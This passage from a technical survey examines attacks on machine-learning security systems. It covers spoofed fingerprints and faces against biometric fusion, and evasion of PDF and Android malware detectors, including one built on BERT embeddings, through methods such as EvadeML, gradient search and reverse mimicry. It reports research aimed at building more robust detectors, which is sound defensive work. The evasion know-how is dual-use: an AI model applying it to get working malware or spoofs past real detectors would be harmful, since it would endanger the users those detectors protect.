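where c₁ is for the finger and c₂ for the face. The first term covers attackers who fake only the finger, and the second covers those who fake both but fail with the face. If r is 0.3, c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 0.2, the probability is 0.06.

These failure probabilities are hard to obtain without making fakes. In *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, Rodrigues and Govindaraju noted that designers had so far either rated a trait's security subjectively, as low, medium or high, or tested it with fake samples. They proposed a measure that takes into account how long a trait takes to fake and how much distinguishing information the fake loses.

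### What the fabricated fakes showed

The perfect-fake assumption gives a worst case, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that it might be too pessimistic. Some of the same researchers had already begun to check it against actual fakes in *Robustness of multi-modal biometric verification systems under realistic spoofing attacks* (2011) and, with more data, in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (2012).

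Suitable data had been scarce. A collection of fake fingerprints is little use for this purpose unless it records whose finger each fake copies, because the matcher has to compare the fake with that person's template. Akhtar and colleagues reported that the collection from a 2009 competition on detecting fake fingerprints lacked this information. They also knew of no published collection with fakes of more than one trait.

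The 2012 study confirmed that faking a single trait could be enough to fool a combined system. But it also found that the worst case could greatly exaggerate the danger, because the scores of actual fakes seldom had the same distribution as those of genuine users. They usually fell between the scores of impostors and genuine users, and their distribution varied with the material and technique. Latex copies of fingers, for example, matched the originals much better than some silicone ones.

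Although security designers like a margin, an exaggerated estimate can do harm when they also build the defence on it. A fusion rule designed for perfect fakes guards against pairs of scores that real attackers seldom produce, and it may therefore make more errors on ordinary users or on weaker fakes.

### Modelling imperfect fakes

Akhtar and colleagues proposed varying the quality of the simulated fake with a single number called fake strength. In their model, the scores of genuine users and impostors each follow a bell curve or another standard distribution. Fake strength sets how far the mean and spread of the fake scores move from the impostors' values towards the genuine users' values. A strength of 0 means the fake works no better than the impostor's own finger, and a strength of 1 means it is perfect. In their preliminary experiments, even weak fakes could make the likelihood ratio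 rule highly vulnerable.

The later model, from Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, mixes individual scores:

F = aG + (1 − a)I

Here, G is a score drawn at random from the genuine users' scores on the matcher under attack, and I is one drawn from the impostors' scores. F is the simulated fake score, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If G is 0.8, I is 0.2 and a is 0.4, then F is 0.44. If a is always 1, the model is equivalent to assuming a perfect fake, and if a is always 0, the fake has no effect.

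The main change from the earlier work is that a varies from one fake to the next. The program draws it from a Beta distribution, a family of curves that covers only the range from 0 to 1. The mean and standard deviation determine which curve in the family to use.

A designer who has some real fakes can calculate both numbers from their scores. Write m for a mean and s for a standard deviation, with a subscript for the quantity. Since the program draws a, G and I independently, the mean fake score is

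m_F = m_a m_G + (1 − m_a) m_I

and solving for the mean of a gives

m_a = (m_F − m_I) / (m_G − m_I)

So the mean of a is how far the average fake score lies along the way from the average impostor score to the average genuine score.

The spread of the fake scores has two sources. Even if a were fixed, F would vary because G and I do. When a varies as well, it moves F back and forth across the gap between the genuine and impostor scores. Adding up the variances gives

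s_F² = m_a² s_G² + (1 − m_a)² s_I² + s_a² [s_G² + s_I² + (m_G − m_I)²]

and solving for the standard deviation of a gives

s_a = √{ [s_F² − m_a² s_G² − (1 − m_a)² s_I²] / [s_G² + s_I² + (m_G − m_I)²] }

Suppose the mean scores are 0.8 for genuine users, 0.2 for impostors and 0.44 for the fakes, and the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The mean of a is 0.24/0.6 = 0.40. The variance of a is (0.04 − 0.0016 − 0.0036)/(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.36) = 0.0348/0.38 ≈ 0.092, so its standard deviation is about 0.30.

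With a fixed a, the simulated fakes would all be equally mediocre. If a were always 0.4 in the same example, the standard deviation of their scores would be only about 0.07, whereas the example's fakes have 0.2. In the real fingerprint data, most fakes scored much like ordinary impostors, but a long tail scored like genuine fingers. Those few get in, and an attacker can keep trying. Biggio and colleagues had tried a fixed a in earlier work and found that it couldn't reproduce these tails.

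The standard deviation of a Beta distribution with mean m_a must be below √[m_a(1 − m_a)], which is about 0.49 in the example. If the formulas give an impossible value, the designer replaces it with the nearest possible one.

### Comparing different fakes on one scale

The 2016 study fitted the model to nine collections of fakes, five of fingerprints and four of faces. Making them took a lot of work. The fingerprint collections alone contain about 3,800 images of fakes, and everyone whose finger was copied cooperated. The fake faces included photographs on paper or a laptop screen, and wearable masks of 17 people.

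The fitted values fell into three clusters for each trait. Biggio and colleagues used the centre of each cluster as a standard attack scenario and graded the scenarios by attack impact, their term for the probability that a is greater than 0.5.

| Fakes in the scenario | Mean of a | Standard deviation of a | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints: silicone (2009 collection), alginate | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.28% |
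| Fingerprints: gelatin | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12.33% |
| Fingerprints: silicone (2011 collection), latex | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35.67% |
| Faces: personal photos, 3D masks | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| Faces: printed photos taken with cooperation | 0.78 | 0.19 | 89.83% |
| Faces: a further set of photos taken with cooperation | 0.91 | 0.11 | 98.75% |

The proportion of fakes a system accepts depends on the matcher and the threshold as well as on attack impact. Attack impact counts only fakes that score more than halfway to the genuine scores, so it can rank attacks oddly. Fakes in the weakest face scenario get 0.38 of the way to the genuine scores on average, against 0.08 in the weakest fingerprint scenario, but the face scenario has the lower impact because almost none of its fakes pass the halfway mark. A system with a low threshold might well accept these face fakes.

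The masks presumably took far more work to make than the photographs, yet they are in the weakest group. The mask collection used a different camera and matcher, so this doesn't show that masks are worse fakes in general, but it does suggest that the effort of making a fake is a poor guide to how well it works.

Biggio and colleagues found that fakes made by the same technique had very similar values of a across different sensors, matchers and groups of people, while different techniques gave different values on the same system. If this pattern holds, one laboratory can make latex fingers once and publish two numbers. Other designers can then simulate them on their own systems without making any fakes, using those numbers and the genuine and impostor scores they already have.

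But this only works if a technique is defined quite narrowly. Silicone is in both the weakest and the strongest fingerprint group, depending on the collection, so a designer who looked up "silicone" could pick a mean of 0.08 or 0.40. The recipe or the maker's skill may matter as much as the material, so published numbers are useful only with a good description of how the fakes were made.

### Standing in for fakes nobody has made

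To run the simulation, the designer takes a collection of genuine and impostor scores and chooses which matcher to attack. For each impostor, the program draws a genuine score, an impostor score and a value of *a*, mixes the two scores according to *a*, and replaces the impostor's score on that matcher with the result. The false acceptance rate on the altered collection is the estimate for that attack.

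To allow for unseen attacks, meaning new kinds of fake, the designer repeats this for many other combinations of mean and standard deviation, including ones that no known fake has produced. A new material would presumably affect the match scores, and if its effect resembles one of these combinations, the designer has already tested that effect without knowing what the material is.

Marasco and Sansone (2011), in *On the Robustness of Fingerprint Liveness Detection Algorithms Against New Materials*, noted that researchers had evaluated programs for detecting fake fingers on the assumption that attackers use the same materials as the training data. Testing such a program on a new material is laborious, because the program examines the image itself and somebody has to make fingers from the material. The 2016 model can't replace those tests because it describes only how well a fake matches a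 person, not whether the fake looks artificial.

Biggio and colleagues plotted the false rejection rate against the false acceptance rate for each simulated attack. They then grouped the attacks by impact, in steps of 0.05 from 0 to 1, and averaged the curves in each group. The averaged curves cover a band around the estimates for known attacks, which they call a confidence band. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, it has no stated probability of containing the true error rates. It shows how high the error rates can get across the attacks that the model can represent.

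### The test on new fakes

To test the predictions, Biggio and colleagues used two databases that they had not used to build the model. LivDet15 comes from a 2015 competition on detecting fake fingerprints and contains about 16,000 images of all the fingers of 50 people. They used the images from one of its four sensors and treated each finger as a separate client, giving 500 clients. The fakes were made of Ecoflex, Playdoh, Body Double, silicone and gelatin. CASIA contains 600 videos of real and fake faces from 50 people. Its fakes are printed photos bent to imitate movement, photos with holes cut for blinking eyes, and videos played on a mobile device.

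No one in the two databases had supplied both a face and a fingerprint, so the researchers created "virtual" clients by randomly pairing faces and fingerprints from different people, a common practice in biometrics. They made five sets of virtual clients, split each set five times, with 40% of the clients for training and 60% for testing, and averaged the 25 results.

The curves for the actual fakes fell inside the predicted bands almost everywhere for all ten fusion rules compared. Biggio and colleagues conclude that the method may reliably predict performance under attacks never seen before.

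The bands are so wide that the prediction would be hard to get wrong. One edge represents fakes whose a almost never exceeds 0.5, and the other represents fakes that are close to perfect. With the product rule, for example, the false acceptance rate was 0.0% without an attack and 37.9% in the strongest face scenario, which is near the far edge of the band. The actual fake faces were accepted 4.9% of the time. The test does confirm the underlying assumption that the scores of new fakes also lie between those of impostors and genuine users.

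The fakes were also not entirely new, since the model's data already included silicone and gelatin fingers and photographs of faces. But the new collections did differ in their effects. The fitted mean and standard deviation of a were 0.32 and 0.23 for the LivDet15 fingerprints, between the medium and strong scenarios. For the CASIA faces they were 0.33 and 0.15, so the average fake was slightly worse than in any of the known face scenarios. The model fitted both score distributions well, but the researchers needed the real fakes' scores to obtain these values. The fit shows that the model can describe such fakes, but it doesn't help a designer who hasn't seen one yet.

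### Choosing a fusion rule

A more demanding test is whether the simulation leads a designer to the right decision. In the 2016 case study, the designer accepts a false rejection rate of 2% and wants the lowest combined false acceptance rate, on the assumption that half of all impostors use no fake, a quarter fake the fingerprint and a quarter fake the face:

combined rate = ½ × (rate without fakes) + ¼ × (rate with fake fingerprints) + ¼ × (rate with fake faces)

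For the simulated attacks, the designer uses the strongest scenario for each trait.

Three of the ten rules need no training: the sum of the scores, their product, and the smaller of the two. Three others, a weighted sum, a likelihood ratio and an SVM, learn from ordinary genuine and impostor scores. Two more are earlier secure versions of the likelihood ratio: the extended rule of Rodrigues and colleagues, which assumes perfect fakes, and a "uniform" rule that treats every fake score as equally likely.

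Biggio and colleagues designed the last two rules using their own model. For the SVM, they replaced the impostors in the training data with a simulated mixture in which half had no fake, a quarter had a strong fake fingerprint and a quarter had a strong fake face. This is a form of adversarial training carried out entirely on match scores. The new likelihood ratio rule makes the same assumptions about impostors.

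All rates in the table are average percentages, with the simulated attack first and the real fakes second.

| Fusion rule | Fake fingerprints | Fake faces | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM trained on simulated fakes | 25.0 / 17.9 | 30.7 / 19.1 | 14.0 / 9.3 |
| Product | 30.6 / 23.4 | 37.9 / 4.9 | 17.1 / 7.1 |
| Sum | 31.8 / 23.2 | 39.5 / 15.3 | 17.8 / 9.6 |
| Weighted sum | 33.7 / 25.8 | 42.0 / 13.2 | 18.9 / 9.8 |
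| Likelihood ratio with simulated fakes | 35.5 / 31.9 | 43.0 / 3.3 | 19.7 / 8.8 |
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 41.8 / 37.8 | 51.8 / 3.1 | 23.4 / 10.2 |
| Uniform likelihood ratio | 45.9 / 47.4 | 55.1 / 5.2 | 25.3 / 13.2 |
| Ordinary SVM | 46.1 / 42.0 | 56.7 / 5.5 | 25.7 / 11.9 |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 47.4 / 49.8 | 55.1 / 4.0 | 25.8 / 13.7 |
| Smaller score | 51.6 / 53.5 | 58.2 / 9.3 | 29.4 / 17.6 |

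A designer would choose the SVM trained on simulated fakes based on the simulated attacks, where it reached 14.0%. On the real fakes it reached 9.3%, worse than the new likelihood ratio at 8.8% and the plain product rule at 7.1%. The product rule needs no training or model of fakes.

The simulation still gave useful guidance. The five best rules under simulated attack were also the five best under real fakes, though in a different order. Both rules designed with the model did better than their ordinary counterparts, with 9.3% against 11.9% for the SVM and 8.8% against 10.2% for the likelihood ratio. The two earlier secure rules, which were built on the wrong simulation, did worse in this experiment, at 13.2% and 13.7%, than the ordinary likelihood ratio they were meant to improve.

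Biggio and colleagues attribute the good results to the shape of the region of scores that a rule accepts. An ordinary trained rule learns a boundary around the impostors, whose scores are low on both matchers, and may accept nearly everything outside it, including a very high fingerprint score with a low face score, a pair that seldom occurs in the training data. The better rules draw the boundary around the genuine users instead. The product rule happens to do this with these scores, while a rule trained on simulated fakes can adapt to other data. A rule that uses the smaller of the two scores prevents a high score from making up for a low one, but keeping false rejections at 2% requires such a low threshold that the rule accepted 3.8% of impostors who used no fake.

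The combined rate hides a difference between the two traits. For fingerprints, the simulation ranked the ten rules correctly except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. For faces, the simulated ranking did not predict the real one. The SVM trained on simulated fakes ranked best in the simulation but worst against real fakes, while the ordinary likelihood ratio rose from sixth to first. The strongest face scenario assumed nearly perfect fakes, whereas the CASIA fakes were poor, and a rule that handles good fakes well may not handle poor ones well. Akhtar (2012) reported in the thesis *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* that simulated scores could rank fusion rules correctly. The 2016 results suggest that this requires the simulated fakes to be about as good as the real ones.

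The fingerprint results contain a smaller discrepancy. The real fakes had a lower attack impact than the strong scenario (23% against about 36%), so they should have got in less often. They did with seven rules, by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points. But they got in slightly more often with the uniform rule, the extended rule and the smaller score, by 1.5 to 2.4 points, so a designer could not have relied on the strong scenario as an upper limit for these three rules.

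Differences of that size may be due to chance. Across the 25 runs, the false acceptance rates for physical fake fingerprints had standard deviations between 12 and 28 percentage points, larger than in the simulation for every rule. The SVM trained on simulated fakes accepted fake faces at an average rate of 19.1%, with a standard deviation of 29.5 points. Since a rate can't be negative, the SVM must have accepted a far higher share of fakes in some runs than in others. For the combined rate, the standard deviation was 4.8 points for the product rule and 9.4 for the SVM, so the 2.2-point difference between their rates is weak evidence that the product rule is better.

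The choice also depends on which trait attackers will fake. Biggio and colleagues point out that the SVM may be preferable if fake fingerprints are more likely than fake faces. Based on the averages in the table, the SVM would have the lower combined rate if fake fingerprints were more than about 2.6 times as common as fake faces. The designer has to estimate that ratio from what is known about the building or bank account the system protects, because the simulation doesn't provide it.

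## Malicious PDF files: feature-level attacks checked against working files

Researchers can check a simulated attack on a PDF malware detector automatically, by changing a file and having a computer open it to see whether it still does harm, whereas checking simulated match scores required handmade fake fingers and faces. Researchers could therefore run feature-level and input-level attacks against the same detectors and find out whether training on feature-level attacks protects against input-level ones.

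### How a detector represents a PDF file

A PDF file consists of objects such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, which refer to one another and form a tree. A malicious PDF typically contains a script or other object that exploits a flaw in a PDF reader. The detectors discussed here examine the file's content without running it.

A structure-based detector records where objects sit in the tree. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when somebody opens the file. SL2013, the detector that Šrndić and Laskov built and attacked in 2013, has a feature for each of 6,087 common paths, set to 1 if the path occurs in the file and 0 if not. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with the same meaning, and its latest version has 961 features. A content-based detector such as PDFrate instead uses properties like the file's size, its author name, and the number and position of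 certain keywords.

Designers of simulated attacks, including Zhang and colleagues, have often assumed that an attacker can only add content to a PDF. The format lets an author append a new version of the document to an existing file, so new objects rarely disturb old ones, but deleting an object may break others that refer to it.

Even when an attack is limited to additions, a designer who has found a feature vector that evades the detector may not know which file would produce it. Images don't have this problem, because their features are the pixels. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that feature extraction for malware generally can't be reversed. Some vectors also can't be produced by any file, such as one in which the path /Names/JavaScript is present but /Names is absent.

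### Following the gradient towards benign files

The best attack on a linear spam filter follows directly from the word weights. In a nonlinear detector, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the file, so the attacker has to search. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, used the gradient to direct this search. Their attack looks for the vector x that solves

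minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x₀

where g is the detector's score, with negative values meaning benign, and x₀ is the vector of the original malicious file. Each feature counts one keyword, and d is the total number of keywords added. The condition x ≥ x₀ expresses the rule that the attacker can only add. At each step, the program makes the small change that best matches the direction in which the score falls fastest.

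This search can get stuck where the score is nearly flat. It can also end up among vectors unlike any training file, where the detector's score isn't based on similar examples. An attacker using a substitute detector has little reason to trust a low score there, because the real detector may score the same vectors quite differently.

Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known benign files:

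F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n benign files xᵢ, h controls how quickly a file's influence fades with distance, and λ sets the weight of the term. In the PDF experiment, h was 10, λ was 500 and n was at most 50. With 50 benign files, one that differs from x by five keywords lowers F by about 6.1, while one that differs by fifty lowers it by less than 0.1. The search therefore moves towards regions with many benign files.

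They illustrated the difference by changing an image of a handwritten "3" until a classifier took it for a "7". The altered image barely resembled a 7 without the density term, but looked like a mixture of the two digits with it.

The PDF experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign files and about 100 keywords, with each detector set to reject 0.5% of benign files. A linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. An SVM with a curved boundary was harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust than either. An attacker who knew only the features and the type of detector did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the detector, by using a substitute trained on 100 files that the real detector had labelled.

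Once the attack included the density term, the neural networks lost much of their apparent advantage. Their scores had been so flat far from the boundary that the plain attack often couldn't make progress. A designer who had run only the plain attack would have overestimated how well the networks resist evasion. Against the linear SVM, the density term weakened the attack because it made the search take a less direct route.

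The experiment also suggested that a detector could defend against these attacks by accepting only vectors close to those of known benign files. An attacker would then have to imitate those files, and may be unable to do so while keeping the exploit working. The better fusion rules for biometric scores similarly had a boundary that enclosed genuine users.

Biggio and colleagues didn't build the altered PDF files, though they argued that this would be straightforward when the features were keyword counts. Šrndić and Laskov studied a real target, PDFrate, in their 2014 paper *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. PDFrate was an online service that estimated the probability that a submitted file was malicious. Their software, Mimicus, turned altered feature vectors into files by injecting content.

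### Searching among files that still work

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, changed the files directly instead of changing their feature vectors. Their program, EvadeML, needs only the detector's score for each file and a rough idea of the kind of features the detector uses.

EvadeML makes 48 variants of a malicious file by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, with new material taken from benign files. It submits each variant to the detector and also opens it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records what the file does. It discards any variant that no longer makes the original's network requests. It then changes the most promising variants again, for up to 20 generations, until one gets past the detector and still works. It also tries sequences of changes that succeeded on earlier files.

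EvadeML found working evasions for all 500 test files against PDFrate. It was also reported to evade SL2013, the 6,087-path structural detector, with all 500, but that figure was too high. Other researchers later found that EvadeML had evaluated some files with the wrong feature vectors. After they corrected the code, it evaded SL2013 for 84% of their test files.

The experiment also contradicted the assumption that attackers can only add features. EvadeML produced 2,859 files that evaded the structural detector. Of these, 761 involved only added features, 21 only deleted features, and 2,077 both. An add-only simulation therefore leaves out many attacks that work, although additions alone were sometimes enough.

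Xu and colleagues then looked at which features had changed. In one case, inserting pages from a benign file lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, and the change in the number of fonts had the most influence. Most malicious files in the training data had no fonts because malware authors hadn't bothered to include any text. PDFrate was therefore relying on a habit that they could change without affecting the exploit.

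Checking that the files still worked took most of the computing time. A desktop computer with 16 virtual machines could test about 1,000 variants an hour, so a search that ran for all 20 generations would take nearly an hour. Finding evasions for the 500 files took almost six days against PDFrate, or 16 minutes per file. The search against the structural detector took about 5 minutes per file.

The sandbox also limited which attacks the researchers could study. They started with 10,980 malicious files, all of which a feature-level attack could have used, but only 1,414 showed network activity when opened in the sandbox. They then removed duplicates, files that broke when the software rewrote them, and files that a detector already missed, which left 500.

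### Training on vectors and testing on files

If a detector trained on simulated vectors resists EvadeML, its designer can avoid most of this work. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether it does. They used four SVMs with curved boundaries: SL2013, Hidost and two versions of PDFrate, one with numerical features and one that recorded only whether each feature was zero.

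The researchers retrained each detector with the iterative procedure that Li and colleagues had tested on spam filters. They did this once with EvadeML and once with a feature-level attack that minimised

f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)²

where f is the detector's score, x₀ is again the original vector, and λ is now the price of changing a feature. The simulated attacker could raise or lower any feature, whether or not a working file could contain the result. A smaller λ makes large changes cheaper and the attacker stronger.

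To save time, they ran EvadeML on only 40 malicious files in each round of retraining. They then tested each finished detector by running EvadeML against it from scratch on 100 other malicious files. This attack was adaptive because the search responded to the retrained detector's own scores. The table gives the percentage of files for which EvadeML found no working evasion. The last column is for a modified feature-level attack, explained below.

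| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature-level attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFrate, numerical | 2 | 96 | 100 | not applicable |
| PDFrate, binary | 100 | no retraining needed | 100 | 100 |

Feature-level training helped the structure-based detectors a good deal, but EvadeML still evaded them with 30% to 38% of the files. Training on EvadeML gave much better protection with the same features. For the numerical version of PDFrate, however, feature-level training worked better than training on EvadeML.

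Tong and colleagues conclude that feature-level training works for content-based detectors. In this test, the evidence for that comes from only one detector, because the binary version of PDFrate had resisted every EvadeML attack before retraining. They call its robustness a great surprise. The two versions used the same 135 properties of a file, so recording them in less detail seems to have removed whatever EvadeML exploited.

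After feature-level training, the detectors also caught noticeably less malware among ordinary files when set to allow very few false alarms, which is how people would normally want to run them. The area under the curve that plots detected malware against false alarms was still about 99% or higher for all four detectors.

### Conserved features

A likely reason for the poor result with structural features is that many of the simulated evasions could not have worked as malware. If the simulated attacker is allowed to delete the path to the malicious script, the detector trains on examples without that path and learns not to rely on it. The detector then loses useful evidence in order to guard against an attack that would do nothing.

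Tong and colleagues therefore restricted the simulation using conserved features, which they define as features that an attacker cannot change on their own without destroying the malicious function. They identified them from working files in three steps:

1. They deleted each object from a malicious file in turn and opened the result in the sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, they marked the object's path as not conserved.
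2. They replaced each remaining object with one from a benign file. A path counted as conserved only if both deletion and replacement stopped the malicious behaviour.
3. They combined the lists from different files. A feature stayed on the common list unless it was non-conserved in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in. When they dropped a feature, they also dropped the features that depended on it.

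This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the binary version of PDFrate. Some concern JavaScript directly, such as /OpenAction/JS. Others, such as /Pages, are ordinary document parts that the file needs to work.

Ordinary feature selection would not have found the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues reduced SL2013 to the eight features that best separated malicious from benign training files, only three were conserved. They had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. A feature that malicious and benign files share does little to distinguish them, even if the malware can't work without it.

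Repeating the feature-level training with a simulated attacker that could not change the conserved features raised the share of files that resisted EvadeML from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Performance on ordinary files also improved. The method still needs a sandbox to compile the list of conserved features beforehand, but the retraining uses only feature vectors.

An expert could try to skip the sandbox by fixing only the features related to JavaScript. This gave 100% for SL2013 but 53% for Hidost, worse than the 70% from fixing nothing. Tong and colleagues leave open how much small differences in the list of fixed features matter.

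A designer also could not simply discard everything except the conserved features. A version of SL2013 with only those eight features resisted EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a setting that flagged 4% of benign files.

### Attacks the detectors had not been trained on

The results so far favour retraining on EvadeML, at least for SL2013. But each detector was tested against the same attack used to train it. Tong and colleagues next tried five other attacks.

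Two of the attacks were versions of Mimicus, an attack on PDFrate that makes a malicious file resemble chosen benign ones. The original had little effect on the detectors trained on EvadeML. A stronger version, which imitated the most benign-looking files and used only variants that passed the sandbox, mostly evaded the EvadeML-trained numerical detector. The detectors trained on feature-level attacks remained robust.

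The third attack, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose features to add. Most of the EvadeML-trained detectors tested against it caught none of its evasions, while those trained with conserved features caught all of them. This is the largest contrast in the study, but MalGAN produced only feature vectors, and Tong and colleagues didn't make the files. They count it as a real attack because somebody could add the corresponding objects to a file.

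Reverse mimicry inserts a malicious script into a benign file. The researchers used 376 existing files of this kind that behaved maliciously in the sandbox. The files evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors. They also evaded some detectors that used only conserved features, because the scripts were on unusual paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. Hidost trained on the restricted simulation did nearly 20% better than a version with only the conserved features, but it also missed some files.

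The last attack exploited a flaw in the PDFrate software that let attackers hide keywords from the feature extractor. It reduced detection to zero for the version with only conserved features and to 30% for the numerical version trained on EvadeML. Both versions trained on unrestricted feature-level attacks caught every file, and the one trained with conserved features held fixed caught 98%.

That last result needs explaining, because the restricted simulation never included an attack that hid conserved features. The retrained detector evidently hadn't learned to rely on those features alone. Tong and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that conserved features may be only part of the reason for the robustness.

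The better generalisation may be partly because EvadeML stops as soon as a working file gets past the detector, so its evasions needn't look very benign. The feature-level attack keeps lowering the score until the penalty for further changes outweighs the reduction. It can also reach combinations of features that EvadeML's random edits would seldom produce. A detector trained against this attack therefore has to reject a wider range of evasions.

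The amount of training data is another possible reason. The general procedure attacks all 5,586 malicious files in the training set, but the EvadeML version used only 40. Xu and colleagues needed 5 minutes per file against a structural detector. At that rate, attacking all 5,586 would take about 19 days per round, and retraining SL2013 took ten rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether EvadeML would have generalised as well with that much data, but working with vectors still lets a designer with limited time simulate far more attacks.

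The evidence is strongest for PDFrate, which was tested against several kinds of working file. The structure-based detectors were tested only against working files from EvadeML and reverse mimicry, and their protection against reverse mimicry was incomplete. Tong and colleagues tested only SVMs, and they defined conserved features only among those that are either present or absent.

### A newer detector under both kinds of attack

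*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the conserved-feature version of Hidost as a baseline. It reports an area under the curve of 99.84% for the released model, close to the original result. But the detector also flagged 4.96% of benign files in the collection that Tong and colleagues had used and 12.59% in a newer collection, false-alarm rates that few users would accept.

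Liu and colleagues blame the old features and propose new ones. Their software translates each PDF object into short, uniform lines resembling program code. A language model turns those lines into a list of numbers, and a neural network classifies the file from these numbers and the references between objects. The most robust version uses BERT as the language model, trained on the translated objects from 65,000 files. This version wrongly flagged 0.07% of benign files in the older collection and 4.77% in the newer one.

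They attacked this detector at the feature level in three ways. One attack used the gradient to add or remove links between objects, another used a genetic algorithm to search for changes, and the third added random noise to the numbers representing the objects. They also tested it on working files made by reverse mimicry. The table shows the percentage of attacked files that each detector still classified correctly. In the second row, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI replaces the specially trained one.

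| Detector | Gradient attack (feature-level) | Genetic attack (feature-level) | Reverse mimicry (working files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector, specially trained BERT | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| New detector, OpenAI's text-embedding-3 | 93 | 99 | 32 |
| Hidost with conserved features | 94 | 71 | over 50 |

The feature-level attacks on Hidost changed paths instead of links between objects, so their results aren't directly comparable with those in the other rows. The first two rows are comparable with each other, and they show a weakness of relying on simulation. The two versions of the new detector did about equally well against the gradient and genetic attacks, but one missed two-thirds of the working files.

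Tests with random noise did distinguish those two versions, since the one with OpenAI's model did markedly worse. But they did not reveal the weakness of a third version, whose BERT model had trained on only 20,000 files. It classified 99.9% of the noisy files correctly but only 42% of the reverse mimicry files. Reverse mimicry adds a malicious object to a benign file, which noise spread over existing objects probably imitates poorly.

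The 100% result for the best version is also less conclusive than it looks, because reverse mimicry doesn't adapt to the detector. Liu and colleagues didn't test the new detector against a search like EvadeML, which changes working files in response to a detector's scores. They also included the newer collection, without its labels, in the 65,000 files used to train the language model, so the detector's accuracy on that collection may be somewhat higher than it would be on files the language model had never processed.

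## Android malware: a weakness in the weights and the defence it suggested

When an attack got past one of the PDF detectors, researchers had to compare the altered files with the originals to find which features it had exploited. A linear detector is easier to diagnose because its designer can look for the cause in its weights. Researchers used simulated attacks to find a weakness in the weights of Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware, and changed its learning algorithm to reduce that weakness. Another group later tested the revised detector on modified apps.

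### How Drebin represents an app

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *DREBIN*, described a detector light enough to run on a phone. It examines an app's files without running the app and collects text strings from two places. One is the manifest, a file in which every app declares its parts and the permissions it wants. The other is the compiled code. Each place supplies four sets of features:

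- from the manifest: the hardware and the permissions that the app requests, the names of its components, and the intents it listens for, which are messages about events such as the phone starting up
- from the code: calls to functions that require a permission, the permissions that the app actually uses, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses

Each string is a feature, set to 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps in the study produced about 545,000 features. A single app contains very few of them, so its feature vector is sparse, with nearly all entries 0.

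A separate computer trains a linear SVM on these vectors and sends the weights to the phone, which scores an app by adding up the weights of its features. This took 10 seconds per app on average. At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign apps, Drebin detected 94% of the malicious apps it had not trained on.

Because the score is a sum, Drebin can also explain a decision by listing the features that contributed most. For FakeInstaller, a family of malware that sends expensive text messages without the user's knowledge, the top feature was a call that sends a message, with a weight of 1.12. For another family, DroidKungFu, it was an intent with a weight of 2.02. Weights this large help a user understand a warning, but they also let a few features decide the result. Arp and colleagues warned that an attacker might lower the score by adding benign features to a malicious app. They suggested frequent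 retraining to limit the damage but didn't simulate the attack.

### Attackers with more and less knowledge

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, carried out that test on almost the same collection of apps. They kept the 10,000 features that best separated malicious from benign apps, which hardly affected Drebin's accuracy. In each of ten runs, they trained the detector on 30,000 apps, gave the simulated attacker another 30,000 for building a substitute, and tested on the rest. They considered five scenarios, in order of increasing knowledge:

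1. In the zero-effort scenario, which is the ordinary test, the attacker changes nothing.
2. In the obfuscation scenario, the attacker knows nothing about Drebin and disguises the malware with DexGuard, a commercial tool that developers use to make their apps' code hard to read.
3. In the mimicry scenario, the attacker knows the features and changes those whose frequency differs most between malicious and benign apps.
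4. In the limited-knowledge scenario, the attacker also knows the learning algorithm and trains a substitute detector.
5. In the perfect-knowledge scenario, the attacker knows the real detector's weights.

The obfuscation test used about 1,500 working malicious apps that DexGuard had disguised in seven ways. The last three scenarios used feature-level attacks. In one version the attacker could only add features, and in the other they could also remove features found in the code. The attacker could never remove features found in the manifest, because an app that no longer requests a permission can't do the things that require it. The program used the same greedy attack as on linear spam filters, changing the features with the largest weights first.

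At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign apps, every detector in the study still caught at least 90% of the malware obfuscated with DexGuard. DexGuard leaves most of the manifest alone and doesn't change the names of Android's own functions, so many of the features Drebin uses survive. But an attacker with perfect knowledge of Drebin could cut its detection rate to 60% by changing only two features per app. Tests on the obfuscated apps alone would have missed this weakness, even though those apps were real and heavily altered.

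The difference comes from the weights. Drebin's largest weight was about 2.5 on average. An SVM is trained to give malicious apps a score of at least 1 and benign apps a score of at most −1, so a change of 2.5 can move an app from a clearly malicious score to a clearly benign one.

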